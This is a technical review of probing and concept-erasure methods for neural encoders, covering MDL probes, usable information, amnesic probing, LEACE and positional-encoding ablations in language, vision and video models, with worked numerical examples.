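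The argument also conflicts with the usual preference for simple probes. A probe $q$ whose average loss on new data is $H_q(T\mid R)$ gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

$$I(T;R)\ge H(T)-H_q(T\mid R).$$

A better probe gives a tighter bound on the mutual information, so someone who wants to know that quantity should use the most accurate probe available and need not worry about whether it has "learned the task". But this makes probing rather pointless as a way to study encoders, because a perfect probe would measure how much sentences reveal about their grammar, which is the same for every encoder that keeps sentences distinct.

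Real probes are imperfect, as Pimentel and colleagues' measurements show. For English parts of speech, the uncertainty before seeing any representation was 3.61 bits. A probe on BERT reduced it to 0.23 bits, and a probe on fastText vectors, which give each word the same vector in every sentence, reduced it to 0.39. BERT's advantage was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. In six of the eleven languages they tested, the estimated advantage was slightly negative. The true advantage cannot be negative, because BERT's vectors also determine the word, so the probes must have missed some of the information in BERT's vectors. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should find a rigorous way to measure how easily a probe can extract information.

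### Measuring ease of extraction

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easily a probe can extract labels from representations by counting the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. Labels that the representations predict well take few bits to send. The receiver also needs the probe, so the total includes the bits needed to describe it.

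One version, the online code, pays this cost indirectly. The sender divides the labels into blocks $B_1,\dots,B_m$ and transmits the first block without any model, which takes $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ classes. Sender and receiver then train identical probes on these labels and use them to encode the next block. They retrain on all the labels sent so far, and continue until they reach the last one. If $q_j$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before $B_j$, and $|B_1|$ is the number of labels in the first block, the total length is

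$$L_{\text{online}}=|B_1|\log_2 K+\sum_{j=2}^{m}\;\sum_{i\in B_j}\log_2\frac{1}{q_j(y_i\mid x_i)}.$$

Suppose there are 1,000 labels in two classes, sent in blocks of 100, 400 and 500. The first block takes 100 bits. With one encoder, a probe trained on those 100 examples gives each correct label in the second block a probability of 0.9, which takes 0.152 bits per label, or 61 bits for the block. With another encoder, the probability is only 0.6, and the block takes 295 bits. After training on 500 examples, both probes reach 0.95, so the last block takes 37 bits with either encoder. The totals are 198 and 432 bits. Both probes end up equally good, but the labels were much easier to learn from the first encoder's representations.

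The other version, the variational code, charges for the probe's weights directly. It treats the weights as uncertain and compares their distribution after training, $\beta$, with a distribution $\alpha$ agreed in advance:

$$L_{\text{var}}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{q_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)}\right].$$

The first term is the length of the probe's description, which grows as $\beta$ moves away from $\alpha$. The second is the length of the labels' description once the probe is known.

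Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's control task with a nonlinear probe. On ELMo's word vectors, before any context is added, accuracy was higher for random tags (96.3%) than for real ones (93.7%). The online code was shorter for the real tags, as expected, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random ones. They also tried ten probe settings on these vectors. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. In a separate test, a probe on a trained ELMo layer tagged 97.8% of words correctly, only slightly more than the 95.7% for a version with random weights above the word vectors, but the random version's code was 53% longer.

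Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, instead limit which predictors may use the representation. They choose a family $\mathcal V$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes, and take the lowest average loss that any member can achieve:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[X](Y)\right].$$

Usable information is the amount by which seeing $X$ reduces that loss, compared with seeing nothing ($\varnothing$):

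$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, $\mathcal V$-information is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains as much information as the plain text but is unusable to someone who can't break the code. Decryption makes that information usable.

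An encoder can make more information about a label linearly usable, even though it cannot raise the mutual information with that label. Suppose a label has two equally common classes, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. If the best linear probe has an average loss of 0.9 bits on raw pixels and 0.3 bits on the encoder's output, the encoder has raised the linearly usable information from 0.1 to 0.7 bits. Measuring a random encoder with the same family of probes shows how much of the increase is due to training. The result still depends on the chosen probe family, and the encoder's later layers may be able to use different information than a linear probe can.

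### Labels that go along with something easier

Description length and usable information don't show which feature a probe relies on. Suppose a camera adjusts its exposure during the first second of every recording. Brightness then predicts when a frame was taken, so a linear probe could use it to decode a frame's position even if the encoder doesn't represent order.

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, deal with correlated features by reversing the direction of the probe. Their encoding probe is a linear regression that predicts the encoder's vectors from a set of known features. Its error is the unexplained variance,

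$$UV=\frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}}=1-R^2,$$

where $SS_{\text{res}}$ is the sum of squared prediction errors and $SS_{\text{tot}}$ is the total variation in the vectors. They fit the regression with all the features, remove one group, and fit it again. The rise in unexplained variance is that group's contribution beyond the remaining features. In the camera example, one would predict the vectors from brightness and frame position together. If removing position made no difference, brightness would account for everything that position had seemed to explain. When two features overlap completely, though, removing either one alone changes nothing, so Shen and colleagues also remove groups in pairs.

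In wav2vec2, a speech encoder, an ordinary linear probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. These scores are not comparable because the tasks differ in labels and difficulty. In an encoding probe, which reconstructs each layer from features such as these, speech sounds contributed more than speaker identity at every layer. After wav2vec2 was fine-tuned to identify speakers, a probe could still decode speech sounds fairly well from the upper layers, but removing the sound features from the encoding probe hardly affected its reconstruction of those layers. Removing speaker identity left almost all of their variance unexplained.

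The method can also show that a correlated feature is not the whole explanation. In BERT, grammatical features improved the reconstruction even when the regression already had vectors for the words, so word identity could not fully account for the improvement. Shen and colleagues caution that the ranking of features depends on which ones researchers include and how many numbers describe each. The regression is linear, so it can miss nonlinear relationships. It also shows only associations, so testing whether the model uses a feature requires an intervention, such as erasing the feature.

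### Low scores and the exclusive-or problem

A low probe score is weak evidence that a property is absent. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes the consensus that a low score shows only that the property is not linearly decodable where the researcher looked. A linear probe can fail completely even when two numbers determine the label.

A hypothetical dataset contains clips of cars, half of them played backwards, and none of the drivers reverses. An encoder gives each clip two numbers. The first, $x_1$, is 1 if the car faces right and 0 if it faces left. The second, $x_2$, is 1 if the car moves right and 0 if it moves left. The clip runs backwards exactly when the two numbers differ, a rule called exclusive or.

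| Faces right ($x_1$) | Moves right ($x_2$) | Backwards ($y$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A logistic regression predicts that the clip runs backwards with a probability $p$ that depends on $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b$. If all three parameters are zero, $p$ is ½ for every clip, and the errors $p-y$ in the four rows are ½, −½, −½ and ½. The slope of the loss with respect to $w_1$ is the sum of the errors in the rows where $x_1=1$, which is −½ + ½ = 0. The slope for $w_2$ is zero for the same reason, and the slope for $b$ is zero because all four errors add up to zero. The loss has no other minimum, so if the four kinds of clip are equally common, the best fit has zero weights and predicts 50% for every clip.

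No straight line can classify all four points correctly. The two backward clips require $w_2+b>0$ and $w_1+b>0$, which together give $w_1+w_2+2b>0$. The two forward clips require $b<0$ and $w_1+w_2+b<0$, which together give $w_1+w_2+2b<0$. These results contradict each other, so a line can classify at most three points correctly. For example, the line $x_1+x_2=0.5$ misclassifies only the clip of the car that faces right and moves right.

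The two numbers contain 1 bit of information about the direction of time, but a linear probe can use none of it. If the encoder also outputs the product $x_1x_2$, the label equals the weighted sum $x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2$, so a linear probe can classify every clip correctly. The product adds no mutual information, because it is a function of the other two numbers, but it lets a linear probe use the whole bit.

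In practice, linear probes sometimes score far lower than more powerful ones. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to multiple-choice questions. A linear probe was right 31.9% of the time, only slightly better than chance, while an attention probe on the same layer was right 88.0% of the time. The attention probe scored only 28.2% when trained on random labels, so its greater capacity alone does not explain its success. In Major and colleagues' time-series study, an encoder pretrained to remove noise did worse at forecasting than the random encoder when probed linearly, but it had the lowest error on most datasets with a small nonlinear probe.

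### What a gap to fine-tuning means

Fine-tuning changes the encoder and can teach it to compute something from the input that it did not compute before. So when fine-tuning scores much higher than a linear probe, the gap doesn't show that the frozen encoder already had the information in a form the probe could not use.

Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, trained four small language models and tested whether the models could identify who did what to whom in a sentence. They scored the overlap between predicted and correct answers with F1, where 100 is perfect. The largest model scored 26.1 with random transformer layers, 44.7 with frozen pretrained layers and 65.8 after fine-tuning. The first two conditions train the same parts of the network, so pretraining accounts for the 18.6-point difference between them. Those parts include the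 token embeddings, so the "frozen" score reflects more than a linear probe.

The remaining 21.1 points could mean that pretraining left the information in a form that a linear probe can't use, as in the car example, or that the network learned new computations from the labelled examples. The higher score fits both explanations because the fine-tuned network still receives the whole sentence, which contains the necessary information. Griffiths and Musolesi's finding that fine-tuning changed the deeper layers a great deal also fits both.

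Training the same architecture from scratch on the same labels provides a useful comparison. If the network trained from scratch does as well as the fine-tuned one, as usually happened in the time-series forecasting tests, there is no reason to credit pretraining. If it does worse, pretraining helped, but perhaps only by making the task easier to learn.

Training only the last few layers, as He and colleagues did with masked autoencoders, gives better evidence because those layers work like a larger probe on the frozen layer below them. Training a single layer raised accuracy, so the information it used must have been present in its frozen input. The result does not show how much of that information one trained layer could also have extracted from a random encoder.

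## If a probe can read a property, does the model use it?

Researchers fit a probe after the encoder has finished training, and the encoder never receives the probe's output. A high probe score therefore doesn't show that any later step in the network uses the property. In Kim and colleagues' test of playback speed, the probe succeeded but the full system failed.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, created such cases on purpose. They trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One encoder saw only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help with the task. They trained another encoder on the same number of ordinary pairs. A small nonlinear probe identified the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy from the past-tense encoder and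 82.9% from the ordinary one. Guessing gives 50%.

Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that both encoders started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors, the two scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, which is still above chance. They also built an artificial task, judging whether two strings begin with the same letter, and inserted the letter "c" into half the strings at random. The inserted letter had nothing to do with the answer, but a probe could detect it far more often than chance. Encoders with shorter vectors retained less of it, so spare capacity may be one reason encoders keep information the task doesn't require.

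### What "used" can mean

One can look for the effect of changing a property in three places, and a result in one doesn't settle the others.

| What may depend on the property | Intervention | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder's later layers | Remove the property at one layer and run the layers above it | The vectors those layers produce |
| A trained probe | Remove the property from the probe's input and keep the probe's weights fixed | The probe's predictions |
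| The model's own output | Remove the property inside the model and run the model to the end | The words, classes or answers it produces |

An encoder such as V-JEPA 2 produces only vectors, so the last test requires attaching a component that gives answers, such as a language model.

*LEACE* (2023), which introduces an erasure method of the same name, applies the test to a trained probe. A linear classifier predicted people's professions from BERT's frozen vectors for their biographies. Erasing gender from the vectors lowered its accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%, but the typical gap between women and men in how often it identified their profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Part of the gap therefore depended on what the erasure had removed. Refitting the classifier to the edited vectors raised its accuracy to 78.1% and the gap to 0.158. A refitted classifier can learn to use substitutes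 for the missing information, so its score doesn't show what the original classifier relied on.

### Erasing a direction

A linear probe for two classes computes the score $w\cdot h+b$. To erase what it measures, one subtracts the part of $h$ that lies along $w$:

$$h'=h-\frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w .$$

Then $w\cdot h'=0$, and the probe gives every input the same score, $b$.

Suppose an encoder describes each clip by two numbers, which average (5, 5) for clips played forwards and (2, −4) for clips played backwards. A probe has learned the direction $w=(3,4)$. For the forward average $h$, $w\cdot h=35$ and $w\cdot w=25$, so removing the component along $w$ means subtracting 1.4 times $w$, or (4.2, 5.6), which leaves (0.8, −0.6). The same calculation turns the backward average into (3.2, −2.4).

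The old probe can no longer tell the two apart, but their averages still differ, so a new probe might be able to. Iterative nullspace projection therefore trains a new probe on the edited vectors, projects out its direction, and repeats until new probes do no better than always guessing the most common class. In this example, a second round would reduce every vector to zero, deleting everything else the encoder represented.

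Mean projection uses the difference between the class averages as its direction instead of training a probe. Here the averages differ by (3, 9), so one can use $w=(1,3)$, which points the same way. A single projection makes the averages equal, since the forward average becomes (5, 5) − (2, 6) = (3, −1) and the backward average becomes (2, −4) + (1, 3) = (3, −1).

*LEACE* proves that equal averages are exactly what linear erasure requires. The average of a linear score over a class is the score of the class's average vector. With a convex loss, such as the logistic loss, the average loss over a class can't be lower than the loss at that average score. If all classes have the same average vector, no linear probe can therefore achieve a lower loss than a constant prediction. Among all linear edits (with a constant shift allowed) that equalise the averages, LEACE changes the vectors least in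 mean squared distance:

$$r(h)=h-W^{+}P\,W(h-\mu).$$

The formula subtracts the overall mean $\mu$ from $h$, and $W$ rescales the result so that all directions vary equally and independently. $P$ keeps only the part that correlates with the labels, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. The formula then subtracts this part from $h$. With 18 part-of-speech tags, LEACE removed 17 directions from BERT's vectors, while 20 rounds of iterative projection removed 360.

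The guarantee covers only the loss of linear probes. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank one group above another when their averages are equal. For example, one group might always score 0, while the other scores −1 three times in four and 3 otherwise. Both average 0, yet a member of the first group outranks a member of the second 75% of the time. LEACE also does nothing in the exclusive-or example with the cars, because the forward and backward clips have the same average, (½, ½).

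### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used iterative projection to remove a grammatical property from the output of BERT's last layer, then measured how well the model predicted words from the edited vectors. Almost any edit can hurt a model, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. BERT's accuracy was 94% before the edits because its input included each word it had to predict.

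| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Phrase start | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Phrase end | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

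Removing part-of-speech information did far more harm than removing random directions. Removing phrase-boundary information did no harm, although a probe could decode it with accuracy well above the 59% that guessing achieves. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation (0.09) with the effect of removal.

The result for phrase boundaries holds for one layer and one kind of input. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's pretraining, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions. Phrase boundaries also mattered more in the middle layers than in the last one. So BERT may use a property in earlier layers but not in the last.

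Later layers can also recover erased information. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on the layers above lost only 6 to 13 points. Iterative projection removes information that a linear probe can read, and the nonlinear steps that follow can make the remaining information linearly readable again.

### Removing too much, or the wrong thing

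BERT's vectors have 768 entries, so removing 738 directions leaves very little information of any kind. Elazar and colleagues checked for this damage by giving the model the correct labels as an extra input and retraining the prediction step. Word accuracy returned to 97.3% for coarse parts of speech but only to 73.8% for dependency labels, so erasing the dependency labels had also removed information that the labels could not replace.

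Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the tests with different erasure methods. The table gives word accuracy after targeted removal, and after random removal in brackets.

| Method | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative projection | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
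| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With iterative projection, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones for two of the three properties, so those results don't show whether BERT uses those two. Mean projection and LEACE removed at most 45 directions, and removing that many at random did almost no damage. BERT's predictions seem to depend on all three properties, but far less than the original figures suggested. For dependency labels, the loss fell from 85 points to between 7 and 15.

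The choice of method can also change which layer appears to matter. When *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech test layer by layer, iterative projection had its greatest effect at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. *LEACE* also applied its method at every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B, from the bottom up, to stop later layers from recovering the property. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.69. An older method that also equalises the class averages, but ignores correlations between features, raised it to 3.24. The size of the increase therefore reflects the method's side effects as well as the model's reliance on the property.

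*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can give weight to features that don't represent the property, even when the features that do would allow perfect accuracy. Suppose one number represents a person's profession and another their gender, and the two are correlated in the data. A gender probe trained to separate the classes by the widest possible margin may also use profession, because that moves the examples closest to the boundary further away from it.

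If the probe's direction is (1, 1), projecting it out moves a person from (1, 2) to (−0.5, 0.5). A classifier that predicts profession from the sign of the first number then changes its answer, even though it never used gender. Treating the change as evidence that it did would be a mistake, and Kumar and colleagues direct this criticism at amnesic probing in particular.

Mean projection and LEACE don't train a probe, but they also remove correlated features. In the earlier example of a camera that adjusts its exposure, erasing a frame's position would also equalise average brightness across positions. If the output then changed, the cause could be position or brightness. Removing random directions doesn't control for this, because a random direction is unlikely to capture much of the brightness.

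### Positional features in image encoders

Mean projection, LEACE and iterative projection all need labels to decide what to remove. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) instead searched image encoders for features that respond to position, then tested what those features do. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few features from a large collection. They trained one for each of four encoders with learned absolute positional encodings, on the vectors entering block 2 (the 12 blocks, or layers, are numbered from 0). Each autoencoder had 3,840 features, 64 of which could be active for any one token.

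Each image was a grid of 14 by 14 patches. For each of the 196 positions, Mannes and colleagues looked for features that were more active there than elsewhere, and kept the one most concentrated in a single row and the one most concentrated in a single column. Many positions shared a feature, so they found only 20 distinct features in an encoder trained with image labels. Nearly all of these responded to a band of one or two neighbouring rows or columns, whatever the image showed.

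Mannes and colleagues then shuffled the contents of the patches while leaving the positional encodings in place, so that a probe couldn't infer position from the picture. A linear probe on the vectors entering block 2 identified a patch's exact position 100% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Zeroing the 20 features reduced accuracy to 21.5%, and it did not recover in any later block. Zeroing 20 random features left accuracy at 100%.

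Random features are a weak comparison, because half of all features were active for fewer than 0.5% of tokens, while the positional ones were active for 14 to 31%. Mannes and colleagues therefore also zeroed random features that were active about as often and as strongly as the positional ones, and the probe still scored 100%.

The autoencoder doesn't reproduce each vector perfectly, and the part it misses also contains positional information. When Mannes and colleagues added that part back after zeroing the 20 features, the probe's accuracy rose from about 20% to 67.2%. So the 20 features were not the encoder's only record of position. With the missing part added back, the same edits had these effects on the model's own classifications of ImageNet photographs:

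| Edit to the 20 positional features | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 81.2% |
| Set to zero | 61.5% |
| Matched random features set to zero instead | 76.6% |
| Swapped with the same patch of another image | 80.8% |
| Swapped with another patch of the same image | 56.0% |

Zeroing the positional features lowered performance by 15.1 points more than zeroing matched random ones. The swaps are better evidence, because both give each patch feature values that occur in real images. Only the swap within an image gives patches the wrong positions, and it lowered performance by 24.8 points more than the swap between images. This gap was 24.2 and 31.4 points in two other models. The fourth model has no classifier, so it has no output to test.

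After the swap within an image, a linear probe could still identify a patch's position 61.3% of the time, but the model lost almost a third of its correct answers. Its later layers evidently relied on the 20 features in a way that the remaining positional information could not replace.

Mannes and colleagues found no comparable features in encoders with rotary positions, where every block applies the rotations again. When they turned off the rotations in only the first six blocks, the later blocks rebuilt 50 to 71% of the lost spatial structure, measured by whether nearby patches had similar vectors. Erasing position from one layer of such an encoder could therefore make position seem less important than it is.

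### When removal changes nothing

Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ORDO*, removed decodable directions from video language models and found almost no effect. They had first trained the models on 4,000 synthetic clips designed so that most answers depend on frame order. For example, they paired a clip of an object speeding up with one of an object slowing down, which had the same kinds of frames in reverse. They kept the vision encoder frozen and trained small additions to the language model's weights.

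This training raised average accuracy on four motion benchmarks by 4.9 to 7.6 points in three models with 8 to 9 billion weights. The same training with shuffled frames changed the average by −0.8 to +0.8 points. Luan and colleagues also changed the frame order at test time. The table shows Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on TOMATO, one of the four benchmarks.

| | Original order | Shuffled | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
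| Before training | 32.1% | 23.3% | 22.3% |
| After training | 54.6% | 25.6% | 24.5% |

Shuffled clips look unnatural, which could lower accuracy for reasons other than lost order. The reversed clips show more specifically that the trained model's answers depended on frame order. On questions whose answer flips when the clip is played backward, such as "accelerating" and "decelerating", the model chose the opposite answer for 54.5% of reversed clips, up from 19.9% before training.

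Luan and colleagues then examined 164 clips of things speeding up or slowing down. They counted whichever of the two answers the model scored higher as its forced choice. Before training, a linear probe on the video tokens in Qwen3.5-9B's middle layers was right 84% of the time, but the model's forced choice was right only 52% of the time. After training, a probe on the last token, from which the model produces its answer, was right 85% of the time, and the forced choice was right 90% of the time.

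To test whether the model used the property the probe could read, they used iterative projection to find 1, 4 or 16 directions in the later layers. They fitted these directions on half of the source videos and removed them from the last token on the other half, in every layer from the middle of the language model onwards, then swapped the halves. Across the three models, this changed the forced-choice results by at most 1.2 points, or two of the 164 questions. Removing random directions changed them by up to 0.6 points.

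Despite this null result, the models do use order, since reversing the frames changed their answers. Luan and colleagues conclude that the decodable signal is not the only basis for the decision. The models may represent the same information in several places, or in a nonlinear form that projection doesn't remove. The edit also left the video tokens intact, so attention in the later layers could restore the information to the last token along other directions.

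The projection may also have missed some of the linear information, because each set of directions came from only about 80 clips. Training a new probe on the edited vectors would test this. If the new probe still succeeded, the unchanged answers would be weak evidence about whether the model uses the property. Elazar and colleagues kept removing information about phrase boundaries until new probes did about as well as guessing, so their null result is stronger evidence that BERT's word predictions did not need linear information about those boundaries in the last layer.

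## How does removing positional encodings test whether order is used?

Luan and colleagues tried to erase order from vectors that a model had already computed, so later layers could still have recovered it from other tokens. A positional ablation intervenes earlier, removing or scrambling the signal an encoder uses to locate each token without changing the tokens' content.

### Attention without positions ignores order

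Let the rows of $X$ be the token vectors and let $P$ be a permutation matrix, so that $PX$ contains the same tokens in another order. The encoder computes queries, keys and values for each token separately, so they become $PQ$, $PK$ and $PV$. The scores become $PQK^{\top}P^{\top}$, which are the same numbers with the rows and columns reordered. The softmax treats each row separately and gives a score the same weight wherever it stands in the row. Therefore

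$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{PQK^{\top}P^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)PV=P\,\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)P^{\top}PV=P\,\text{Attention}(Q,K,V),$$

because $P^{\top}P$ is the identity matrix. The feed-forward network and the residual connections also treat each token separately, so the result holds for a whole stack of layers. Reordering the input tokens reorders the output vectors and changes nothing else, a property called permutation equivariance. The average of the output vectors is then the same for every order, and a probe on that average can't distinguish a clip from a reordered copy.

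Suppose there are two tokens, A = 1 and B = 0, and each token's query, key and value equal the token itself. A's scores are 1 with itself and 0 with B, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.731 and 0.269, so A's output is 0.731. B's scores are both 0, so its output is the average of the two values, 0.5. The mean output is 0.616. Reversing the order to BA swaps the two outputs but does not change their mean.

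| Mean output | AB | BA |
|---|---|---|
| No positions | 0.616 | 0.616 |
| Positions 0 and 1 added | 1.000 | 1.482 |
| Causal mask, no positions | 0.750 | 0.366 |

If A is 1 and B is 0, adding 0 to the first token and 1 to the second turns AB into (1, 1) and BA into (0, 2), so the two orders become different inputs. A causal mask also makes order matter, because the first token attends only to itself. *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (2025) adds that in a single causal layer, the last token's output still doesn't depend on the order of the tokens before it.

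*Transformer Dissection* (Tsai, Bai and colleagues, 2019) describes the input to attention as a set of pairs, each with a content vector and a position. An ablation can delete the positions or pair them with different content vectors.

### How to remove each kind of encoding

The simplest way to remove an additive encoding is to set the position vectors to zero. One can also replace each of them with their average. Either change makes a bidirectional encoder insensitive to order, but the two don't give the same output. If every token receives the same vector $t$, the score between tokens with contents $f_i$ and $f_j$ is, before scaling,

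$$(f_i+t)W(f_j+t)^{\top}=f_iWf_j^{\top}+f_iWt^{\top}+tWf_j^{\top}+tWt^{\top},$$

where $W$ combines the query and key matrices. The terms $f_iWt^{\top}$ and $tWt^{\top}$ are the same for every $j$, so they cancel in the softmax. The term $tWf_j^{\top}$ doesn't cancel, and it affects which content receives attention. Zeroing the position vectors deletes this term, although some version of it was present throughout pretraining.

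In the two-token example, zeroing the positional encodings gives a mean output of 0.616, while replacing positions 0 and 1 with their average, 0.5, gives 1.220. The intact encoder's outputs ranged from 1.000 to 1.482, so averaging disturbs the output less here. In a real encoder, however, the average may still be a vector that no token ever received.

A relative bias is easier to remove. Setting every $b_{j-i}$ to the same constant removes it, and any constant works because adding the same number to all of a token's scores leaves its softmax weights unchanged.

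To remove a rotary encoding, one gives every token the same index, and any index will do. All the differences $m-n$ between positions are then zero, so the rotations have no effect on the attention scores. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) proves that shifting all positions by the same amount has no effect under relative and rotary schemes but does under learned absolute ones.

To test whether a model uses the order of frames, one should remove only the temporal part of the positional encoding and keep the spatial part. *ViKey* (2026) does this in a rotary encoding with separate time, vertical and horizontal axes by holding the time index constant and leaving the other two unchanged. Some models number all the tokens of a clip in one sequence, so with $N$ tokens per frame, the indices in frame $k$ are offset by $(k-1)N$. Removing this offset gives every frame the same indices.

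Fixing the time index isn't always enough to remove order information. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (Rahman, 2026) notes that Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about video, uses the time index as the base for its vertical and horizontal indices. Those two would still differ from frame to frame if only the time index were fixed.

### What still carries order

Removing the encoding leaves any order information that the tokens themselves contain. A token in V-JEPA 2 spans two frames, so it can show a ball moving right between them. An unordered collection of such tokens is enough to distinguish a clip of a ball rolling right from one of a ball rolling left. Luan and colleagues measured how much order within such short stretches helps video language models. Accuracy was 1.4 to 1.5 points higher when they shuffled intact two-frame blocks than when they shuffled single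 frames, so the order within a block helped slightly.

Overlapping convolutions can have a similar effect. If one token of a recording covers samples 1 to 10, the next covers 6 to 15, and the one after that covers 11 to 20, each token shares samples with its neighbours. A network could in principle reconstruct the sequence by matching the shared parts.

Some inputs include the time explicitly. Several video language models receive a written timestamp before each frame, and surveillance footage often has a clock in the corner of the picture. A model with causal attention can also infer order from the mask.

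Concatenating frame vectors also gives a probe their order. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes of this kind to distinguish forward from backward clips using the vision encoder of Qwen2.5-VL.

The equivariance proof gives a way to check for any remaining route for order information. After removing the positional encodings, one runs a clip and a shuffled copy through the encoder and compares the averaged outputs, which should agree up to rounding error. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) did this with small transformers trained on random sequences of zeros and ones. Without positional encodings and with a pooled output, the variance of the predictions across reorderings was about $3.7\times10^{-16}$. With any of four kinds of positional encoding, it was between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-6}$.

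Shuffling the tokens tests whether the attention layers use order, while shuffling the frames before they are merged into tokens also breaks up any order inside the tokens. In Rahman's tests, the two shuffles gave equivalent results, so the merging step wasn't a separate source of order.

### Six designs

Researchers have several ways of changing positions or content, and they differ in what they retrain afterwards.

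| Design | Trained after the change | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Remove positions before pretraining | Encoder and probe | Can an encoder of this kind learn a useful representation without positions? |
| Remove positions at transfer time | New probe | How well can a probe do the task from what the frozen encoder computes without positions? |
| Remove positions at test time | Nothing | Do the existing probe's predictions depend on positions? |
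| Shuffle the content under fixed positions | Usually nothing | Do the predictions depend on order by any route? |
| Scramble the positions under fixed content | Usually nothing | Do the predictions depend on order through the positional encoding? |
| Add positions only in the probe | New probe | Does the place of each frame help with the task, given what the encoder computes from single frames? |

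An encoder pretrained without positions never learns to rely on them, so their absence can't disrupt it. But it is a different encoder, so its score doesn't show how an encoder trained with positions uses them. *On the Interplay between Positional Encodings, Morphological Complexity, and Word Order Flexibility* (2025) draws the same distinction for language models. Pretraining without positions is also expensive, so *A Morphology-Based Investigation of Positional Encodings* (2024) removed them when fine-tuning language models in several languages instead of pretraining a new model for each.

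Chen, Xie and He used this design for an image encoder in MoCo v3. *Benchmarking Positional Encoding Strategies for Transformer-Based EEG Foundation Models* (2026) used it for recordings of the brain's electrical activity. It pretrained the encoder CBraMod with five positional strategies, one of which used no positions, and then fitted linear probes. The version without positions was the worst at reconstructing hidden parts of the recordings during pretraining.

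A probe trained before positional encodings are removed can fail afterwards even if the encoder's output still distinguishes the classes. Suppose an encoder gives clips of a door opening a value near 2 and clips of a door closing a value near 4, and a probe has learned to separate them at 3. If removing positions raises both values by 5, the old probe labels every clip as closing and is right half the time, while a new probe trained on the raised values separates them at 8 and makes no mistakes. If the removal instead turns both values into 7, the information is lost and the new probe also does no better than chance.

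### Moving frames and moving positions

Shuffling the content and scrambling the positions can be equivalent. Suppose a clip has frames F1, F2 and F3 at positions 1, 2 and 3. Shuffling the frames to F3, F1, F2 puts F3 at position 1, F1 at position 2 and F2 at position 3. Leaving the frames alone and giving them positions 2, 3 and 1 produces the same frame-position pairs. By the proof, a bidirectional encoder gives the same average for both. If the results differ, the encoder is also getting order information from a source other than the positional encodings.

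Another test is to reverse the order of the frames in the input while keeping each frame's original positional encoding. This wouldn't change the average output of a bidirectional encoder, because each frame is still paired with the same encoding. Shi, Long and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Causality Matters* on Qwen2.5-VL, whose language model uses causal attention. The probability of the correct answer to multiple-choice questions fell by 15.5 points. When they instead reversed the positional encodings and left the frames in place, it fell by less than 2 points across all question types. A bidirectional encoder would have shown the opposite pattern, which suggests that the model gets order mainly from the causal mask.

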